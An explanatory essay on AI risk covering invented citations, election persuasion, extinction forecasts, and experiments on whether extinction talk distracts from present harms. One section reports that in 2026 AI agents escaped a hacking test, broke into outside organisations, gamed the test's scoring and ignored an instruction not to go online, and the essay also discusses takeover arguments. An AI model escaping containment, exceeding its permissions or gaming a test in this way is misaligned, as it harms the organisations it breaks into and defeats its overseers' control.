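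Scientific papers also contain fabricated references, and the rate is still rising. Researchers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that the share citing a work that doesn't exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Topaz, Roguin and Gupta acknowledge in *Fabricated citations* (2026) that paper mills, which sell fake research, and other misconduct can also produce such references. But those existed before ChatGPT, so they don't easily explain a rise this steep.

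*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao et al., 2026) examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone. Topaz's group had found only 4,046 in a sample covering more than three years. The methods explain part of the gap. Zhao's group searched databases for each title, counted the titles it could not find, and subtracted the share that went unmatched in the years before language models, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). This count could include references that went unmatched for some new reason unrelated to AI. Topaz's group tried to establish that each reference was fabricated, so its figure is closer to a minimum. Zhao's collections also included papers that no journal had yet reviewed.

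Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half came from the most recent conference, whose authors and reviewers were specialists in this technology. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers, but the number at the main conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

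An invented reference usually hurts nobody directly. It matters more in medicine, where invented references often appear in the review articles that shape treatment guidelines, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. No one has yet traced a patient's injury to an invented reference. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references give extra credit to men and to scholars who are already prominent, which reproduces an existing inequality on a small scale.

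### Has AI misinformation changed elections?

Researchers who looked for damage from AI fakes in the 2024 elections found little, though many people had expected disruption. Stockwell (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, identified 16 pieces of AI disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the British general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections that summer. He found no sign that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intention to deceive in half of their cases, such as when a candidate uses AI to speak to voters in another language. For the deceptive half, they argued that people could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI.

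Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) had predicted something like this in *Misinformation Reloaded?*. They argued that supply was never what limited misinformation. People who want false stories can already find plenty, and everyone else mostly reads mainstream news, so doubling the supply would change little. This counts against the part of DAIR's critique that concerns the quantity of synthetic text. If they are right, that text does less harm to elections than its volume suggests.

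But counting viral fakes misses private conversations between a voter and a chatbot, where newer experiments have found effects. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. One that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

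In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

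The participants in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. Most voters would have to choose to start one, and a campaign would first have to get them to use its chatbot. The experiments are therefore compatible with the 2024 studies, which found that AI falsehoods had little visible effect on elections. Few people discussed politics with chatbots at the time, and the effect could grow if many do. The companies that run popular chatbots would then have an influence that no producer of deepfakes has had, because people already ask those chatbots questions.

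### What nobody has counted

No one knows how many people AI has harmed. Even for one kind of harm, researchers usually know how often a system fails in a test, but not how many people relied on it, how many of them were harmed as a result, or how many would have been harmed anyway. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring system might also have been rejected by a prejudiced recruiter, and a litigant without a lawyer whose AI-written brief contained fabrications might have lost with an accurate one. Harms involving power and information are even harder to count, because a weaker press or a government that cannot change AI supplier affects everyone a little, with no particular victims to count.

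The AI Incident Database, the best known of its kind, collects reports of harm, mostly from the press. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. But a single entry can be one wrongful arrest or a chatbot that makes three million sexualised images, so the number of incidents doesn't show how many people were involved.

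The databases also miss harms that nobody notices. Robert Williams knew that the police had arrested him and eventually learned why, but an applicant whom a program rejects because of her name gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. Journalists write more about some countries, languages and companies than others, and their interest in AI has grown enormously since 2022, so a rising count may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. To separate these, researchers would need to know how often people used each system without anything going wrong. Charlotin's database has the same gap, because it records the filings in which a court found invented material, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

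Better totals have come from surveys and official records. UNICEF's researchers asked a sample of children about their experiences, which also reached victims who had never reported anything. Australians know roughly how many people Robodebt affected because the government had a record of every debt and a court case made the numbers public. AI companies hold comparable records. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Outsiders cannot find out how many of them ChatGPT helped and how many it made worse without access to the conversations and some way of learning what happened to the users afterwards.

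## How well supported the extreme risk is

AI has never caused human extinction, so the evidence for extreme risk consists of forecasts, arguments and, since July 2026, several incidents in which AI systems escaped from tests. Critics often call the risk speculative, which is still accurate for extinction itself. It is less accurate for some of the earlier steps predicted by researchers who worry about extinction, such as an AI system ignoring its instructions in order to reach a goal, because those have now happened.

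### What forecasters and researchers estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were specialists or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for distant dates the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute.

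The research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of the main question AI Impacts asked in 2023. The group asked again in December 2024 but didn't publish the answers until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the newest large study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned a panel of experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

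| When and who | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | AI wipes out humanity or leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022, 29 AI specialists | The same | Median 3% |
| 2022, the same two groups | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Medians 2.13% and 12% |
| 2023, 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
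| December 2024, AI researchers | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Late 2025, 272 experts | Each of 24 AI risks causes a catastrophe by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. Tournament participants estimated the chance that nearly everyone would die by a certain date. AI Impacts set no date, and its question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. The MIT panel counted as a catastrophe anything that killed more than a million people, caused losses of over $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Many such catastrophes would be far smaller than extinction, and some are close to what Gebru and her colleagues already complain about. When the experts named their top three concerns, 23.5 per cent included the centralisation of power and 22.1 per cent included disinformation,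 compared with 26.8 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks.

The AI researchers' median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but this may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can move from 5 to 10 when only a few people change their minds. Across all versions of the question in 2024, only 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more, so the median barely reached 10.

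### Why such numbers are weak evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can use the records of past drivers to estimate the chance of a car crash, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Someone estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone has no comparable records or theory and must rely on personal judgement. Experience cannot correct that judgement, because if one person puts the yearly risk at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, both will look right every year that humanity survives.

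The way a survey asks about extinction risk can greatly change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader asked whether the same effect explained the experts' high estimates. An employee of the institute gave his opinion that the experts were less vulnerable to it because most had already formed a view. The AI Impacts survey has a similar problem. Its respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

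The estimates also depend on who answers. About 42 per cent of the experts in the tournament had been to a meeting of the Effective Altruism movement, where extinction from AI is a common concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and about a tenth replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard University in 2026 is an extreme case. Before the event began, they were asked almost the same question as the AI researchers and gave an average of 50.5 per cent.

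People defend the numbers partly with Price's argument that a decision has to rest on some estimate. The tournament also allows a limited check on the forecasters, because 38 of its shorter-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

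The superforecasters' doubts about AI progress explain only part of why they were much less worried about extinction than the specialists. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the people with the most accurate forecasts were neither more nor less worried than the rest.

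The low estimates don't justify ignoring AI either. The superforecasters considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. When the institute asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent extinction, they gave AI the largest share.

Further discussion did little to settle the matter. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them examine their disagreement for two months. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. In Jones's calculations, raising the risk from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent was enough to turn a budget of zero into a very large one. The gap between the two groups is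 therefore more than large enough to change what a government should do, and nobody can show which group is right.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

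Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had broken into four other organisations, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. OpenAI later acknowledged further cases involving a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code that many programmers use. It called its agents' actions at RubyGems "benign", but the researchers who discovered the break-in disputed that.

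Some people took these incidents as a warning of a worse loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the first attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that future groups of agents would hide their tracks better, so the world might not get another warning this clear. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risk, thinks this is reason enough to stop. He told the L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), that "we can't afford to wait" for more signs of growing capability.

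Others saw badly secured software carrying out its task. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a journalist wrote that the agents were following instructions to pass a test, and warned against crediting them with intentions. Boyan Milanov, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, blamed the companies for failing to apply standard security measures.

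The agents were trying to pass a test, but Leigh Phillips points out in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that OpenAI had also told them not to go online. They broke one instruction to carry out another. Safety researchers have long predicted this kind of failure, which requires no malice or wish for freedom. Describing the agents as software pursuing its assigned goal makes the break-in sound less sinister, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the company they broke into.

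If Milanov is right that ordinary isolation and monitoring would have stopped the agents, regulators can demand these now, without first deciding whether AI might end the world. This explanation also puts responsibility on the companies, as Gebru and her colleagues wanted. But better security is enough only while people can still build a container that the system cannot escape, and the two sides disagree about how long that will be possible.

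Cotra's estimate that the attack was more than halfway to a takeover is hard to assess, because nobody has a way to measure that distance. The agents were persistent and well coordinated, but they showed no superhuman intelligence and left tens of thousands of messages describing their plans. People found the agents and stopped them. A takeover would have to succeed while governments and companies were trying to shut it down, and nothing in July tested whether the agents could do that. OpenAI's agents were also taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what an agent would do on an ordinary task, such as booking a flight.

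### Coxon's resignation and the replies

On 8 September 2026, while these incidents were still in the news, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reports that this post had 24 million views within two days. He also said that senior people who spoke carefully in public expressed fear in private.

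Two of his former colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence, or making it pursue what people want. Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees were, the more they worried. Anthropic replied that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

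More warnings followed through the autumn. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. In late October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a conference in India that the chance was one in three within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

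These opinions come from people who chose to speak, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in interviews published by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton defended Hubinger's 10 per cent on British television as "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

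That October, the website Cybernews polled a broader group of 103 people who had published research on AI, and their views were more mixed. Almost two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 9.7 per cent expected an extremely bad effect. Most thought the greatest dangers came from how people would use the technology, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

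The science writer Philip Ball replied to Coxon and Hubinger in Prospect. He complained of credulous coverage and found nothing new in their claims, which Nick Bostrom and others had made for years. He accepted that AI could help criminals cause havoc, perhaps even with biological weapons, but noted that none of this requires a machine powerful enough to eliminate humanity. He quoted Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that regulating for "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology that exists.

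Ball's complaint about credulity is fair, because training language models does not qualify anyone to calculate the odds of extinction. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a guess, as was the superforecasters' figure four years earlier of one in a million for extinction by 2030. Hubinger is better placed to say that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, because he works on that problem there and an outsider would have difficulty finding this out.

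Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, responded to the alarm by writing in a headline that AI is not going to kill all humans. That denial is also a forecast, and it has no better record or theory behind it than Hubinger's. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety specialist at OpenAI, took a more defensible position. When WIRED asked ten experts in November about the real dangers of AI, she said that people often discuss extinction without any quantifiable evidence, whereas engineers have rigorous methods for assessing concrete technical dangers. She fears that someone will use unreliable AI models to help run nuclear systems and cause a catastrophic failure, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

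Khlaaf therefore accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe and rejects only claims she thinks nobody has substantiated. Her standard works well for a nuclear plant, whose engineers know how often each part fails and can combine those rates to estimate the risk of a disaster. Nobody can do this for a superintelligence, because none exists, so any figure for the risk is unreliable, including a very low one.

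Some critics didn't think the question deserved an answer. When somebody asked Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she wrote that she hadn't spent decades on research to talk about "the Cookie Monster not being real". Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, more usefully asked how AI would kill literally everyone.

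The tournament's forecasters had argued about this at length. Those who thought extinction possible mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Others replied that people would defend themselves, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that the logistics would be extremely difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to kill large numbers of people by spraying botulinum and anthrax around Tokyo, and failed. Robinson's question therefore gives strong reason to doubt extinction but much less reason to doubt extreme risk in general, because a disease that spared remote villages could still kill hundreds of millions.

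Other writers on the left defended the warnings. Phillips accepts that the technology industry has a long history of hype, and that earlier predictions of doom, such as tiny robots reducing the world to "grey goo", came to nothing. But he argues that a real danger can follow false alarms, which are themselves dangerous because people stop listening. He points out that some of those now worried have no AI products to sell, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a threat to the banking system. Phillips argues that a reader can take Bailey's warning seriously without finding human extinction especially plausible. The Nation observed that AI agents needn't rebel to be dangerous, since criminals could send a swarm of them against a city's water supply.

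### What the new capabilities change

AI systems now do longer and harder work with less supervision. Companies began using agents in 2026 to research markets and negotiate contracts with suppliers, and AI has helped scientists design new viruses and answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, according to the L.A. Times. In 2022, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts thought machines would probably surpass people at every task by 2059, but two years later they said 2042.

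These results weaken part of the "stochastic parrot" view. Bender and Hanna compared language models to a Magic 8 Ball and denied that they could reason, but a toy that returns stock phrases could not solve new Olympiad problems or coordinate an attack with hundreds of copies of itself. Whether or not a model understands what it writes, saying that it "only strings words together" no longer reliably predicts what it can do, so it is not a good enough reason to dismiss the danger.

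Much of the original "Stochastic Parrots" paper doesn't depend on that claim. Its objections to biased training text, undocumented data and environmental damage would apply however capable the models were. The failures that critics point to also persist. Assistants still get the news wrong, and scientific papers contain more invented references than before. A system can be very capable at one task and unreliable at another that looks easier, which is a reason to supervise it.

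How far these gains raise the risk of extinction depends on the remaining steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into parts and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. Hadshar lists his first four, which concern the period up to 2070:

1. Companies become able to build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities: 65 per cent.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
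3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
4. Some of the dangerous systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 per cent.

Multiplying these gives about 14 per cent. Carlsmith's original estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, about 5 per cent, because people might still stop such systems from taking over completely.

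Recent progress bears mostly on the first two steps. If both were now certain, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5 per cent to just under 10 per cent (5 divided by 0.65 and then by 0.8), so on his other assumptions, gains in capability could only about double the risk. The rest of the uncertainty is about the third and fourth steps, and whether people could stop a system that had already begun to seize power. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence for the third step, because the companies that built those agents did not want them to attack anyone and failed to prevent it.

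## Whether existential-risk talk reduces public attention to present harms

Critics say that when people hear more about extinction, they pay less attention to wrongful arrests, deepfakes and underpaid data workers. Researchers can test this claim without knowing how dangerous AI is, but in 2023 critics and their opponents mostly just asserted their positions. Blake Richards and his co-authors did suggest how it might happen, writing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up concentrating on the same thing. Communication researchers and psychologists had been studying competition for attention for decades.

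### How one issue can crowd out another

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that a new issue usually reaches the public agenda by displacing an old one. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the *New York Times* ran seven or eight on its front page. Cable channels and newsletters added more material, but their audience had no more time to take it in. Even when interviewers let people name as many important issues as they liked, people named no more than four or five on average.

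Zhu turned this idea into a model of how many people consider a given issue the most important one. Applied to AI, with present harms and extinction as the only two issues, it would look like this:

change in *P* = *b* (*M* × *Q*) − *c* (*N* × *P*)

Here *P* is the share of people most concerned about present harms, and *Q* is the share most concerned about extinction. *M* is the amount of recent news about present harms, and *N* is the amount about extinction. The constant *b* measures how strongly news about present harms shifts people's main concern from extinction to present harms, and *c* measures how strongly news about extinction shifts it the other way. If *c* is above zero, news about extinction draws attention away from present harms, as the critics claim.

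Zhu tested the model on the three problems that Americans mentioned most to pollsters between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He compared 16 national polls with stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news of three networks. People shifted their concern from the war to the deficit around a government shutdown in October 1990, and from the deficit to the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again when American and allied troops gathered in the Gulf.

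The recession didn't fit this pattern. News about the deficit or the war made more people name the recession as the main problem. Zhu attributed this to coverage of the deficit and the war, which often included speculation about their effects on the economy.

The theory allows two predictions for AI. Extinction risk might compete with present harms for attention, as the war did with the deficit. But if reporters covering extinction risk also mention biased software and lost jobs, their stories might increase concern about those problems, as news of the war did for the recession. The 2023 pause letter contained both kinds of warning, so a reporter summarising it could easily have mentioned both.

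Zhu still considered competition the general rule. He counted four of the six relationships he tested as competitive, though two of those four were too weak to rule out chance. He and Winson Peng later studied 60 years of the American public agenda and again found that competition prevailed, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), an announcement from the research centre that Zhu now directs.

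The psychologist Elke Weber proposed a similar limit on emotions, which she called the "finite pool of worry". If people have only so much capacity for worry, someone who becomes afraid of extinction should become less worried about deepfakes. The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test this hypothesis because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. This is some of the best evidence against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, and Weber, who proposed the hypothesis, was one of the researchers.

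Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, found the same difference in Britain. They surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

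The evidence is mixed. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases rose, and interpreted this as support for Weber's hypothesis. But people who tweet less anxiously about the climate may still report just as much worry when asked. Other psychologists have proposed that fear of one danger makes a person more fearful of others. This seems more likely for two dangers from AI than for a virus and climate change.

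If public attention to AI follows the pattern seen in the pandemic, a surge in stories about extinction would make people read and write less about AI's present harms but leave them about as worried about those harms as before. This would still support the critics' case, because politicians may not notice a worry that people mention only in surveys.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Zhu had used national totals, and he warned that they might not show how individuals change their minds. More than thirty years later, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, studied individuals' views on AI. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans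 and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants were in four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

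Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked about AI's "capability" to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so Study 2 asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred. Study 3 asked all three questions. The table shows the main effects of reading the extinction headlines:

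| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
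| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few effects would look significant by luck, so they also reported P values adjusted for the number of tests.

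The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. Concern about immediate harms rose in six of the seven results, though only the increase in Study 1 was statistically significant after adjustment.

The exception is Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A lower rating is what we would expect if talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and a critic could fairly ask for the result to be discussed in more than a footnote.

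Study 3 found a small increase of 0.11 on the same question. That figure and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply that the true effect among such participants probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely for them. But the gap between the two results is larger than chance alone would usually produce, so some difference between the studies may be responsible. Half of Study 2's participants were British, whereas all of Study 3's were American. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one statement about immediate harm, while those in Study 3 rated them all. Repeating the experiment in Britain would show whether the country mattered.

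In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That is a reasonable summary of the likelihood ratings, but a person can think extinction improbable within ten years and still want governments to put it first, as Price recommends on burden-of-proof grounds.

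### What the experiments leave open

The experiments measured the effect of adding extinction headlines to whatever participants already knew. The control group read nothing, so comparing against it doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about facial recognition, as often happens on a real front page. Comparing the participants who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms would come closer to testing that.

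*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, makes that comparison by eye from the article's chart. It concludes that the extinction headlines clearly raised concern about immediate harms, and by at least as much as headlines about those harms did. "Clearly" is too strong, since most of the increases can't be distinguished from chance after adjustment. But if the extinction headlines did raise concern at least as much, replacing headlines about immediate harms with them would do little to reduce concern about those harms, at least for the few minutes the experiment lasted.

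Participants can also give every danger a higher rating, whereas someone with one free evening has to choose which meeting to attend. Hoes and Gilardi collected some evidence closer to that kind of choice, including rankings of the dangers, signatures on a petition for responsible AI development, and support for AI policies. But the article's test of distraction uses only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Even the petition would be an imperfect test, because people worried about bias and people worried about extinction could both sign it.

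The participants read five headlines once, on a paid survey website. Most critics had longer exposure in mind, such as months of coverage in which editors, politicians and donors keep returning to the same subject. In the university's press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This claim is easier to defend than the article's title, because a lack of consistent evidence for distraction does not prove that it never happens.

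*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, takes the finding as evidence that talk of extinction risk doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open whether it distracts institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review also suggests that talk of artificial minds may make speculative dangers easier to imagine, as Gebru and her colleagues feared, but says researchers still need to test this.

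Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was a distraction, responded to the experiments by saying publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the campaigners who influence policy, and thought that events had supported neither. The experiments address only individual opinion, and were designed mainly to test whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that news of present harms might still reduce concern about extinction, and wanted research on that too.

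### Searches and followers in 2023

In an earlier test, in late 2023, an AI governance researcher compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings. The researcher sympathized more with AI safety than with AI ethics. If talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms, searches for those harms and for the people who campaign against them should have fallen.

Searches related to AI's present harms mostly rose or held steady after the warnings. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher, and searches for "AI ethics" were a full standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies.) Searches for Timnit Gebru rose slightly, and those for Emily Bender fell slightly. Searches for autonomous weapons fell by half a standard deviation,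 although campaigners on extreme risk also worry about those weapons.

Interest in AI as a whole was growing at the time, which could hide a distraction effect. People might have searched for algorithmic bias even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The researcher tried to allow for this with a statistical model in which general interest in AI affects searches for both subjects. For most topics, the remaining effect of interest in existential risk was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.4 standard deviations for Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, and a decrease of 0.3 for "copyright" and 0.1 for "AI ethics".

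The fall in searches for "copyright" means little, since most people who search for that word are not thinking about AI. The fall in searches for "AI ethics" fits the distraction argument better, but it is tiny. None of these effects is firmly causal, because the model relies on the assumption that nothing apart from general interest in AI affects searches for both subjects. A busy week of AI news could easily violate that assumption. For example, GPT-4 came out eight days before the date on the pause letter.

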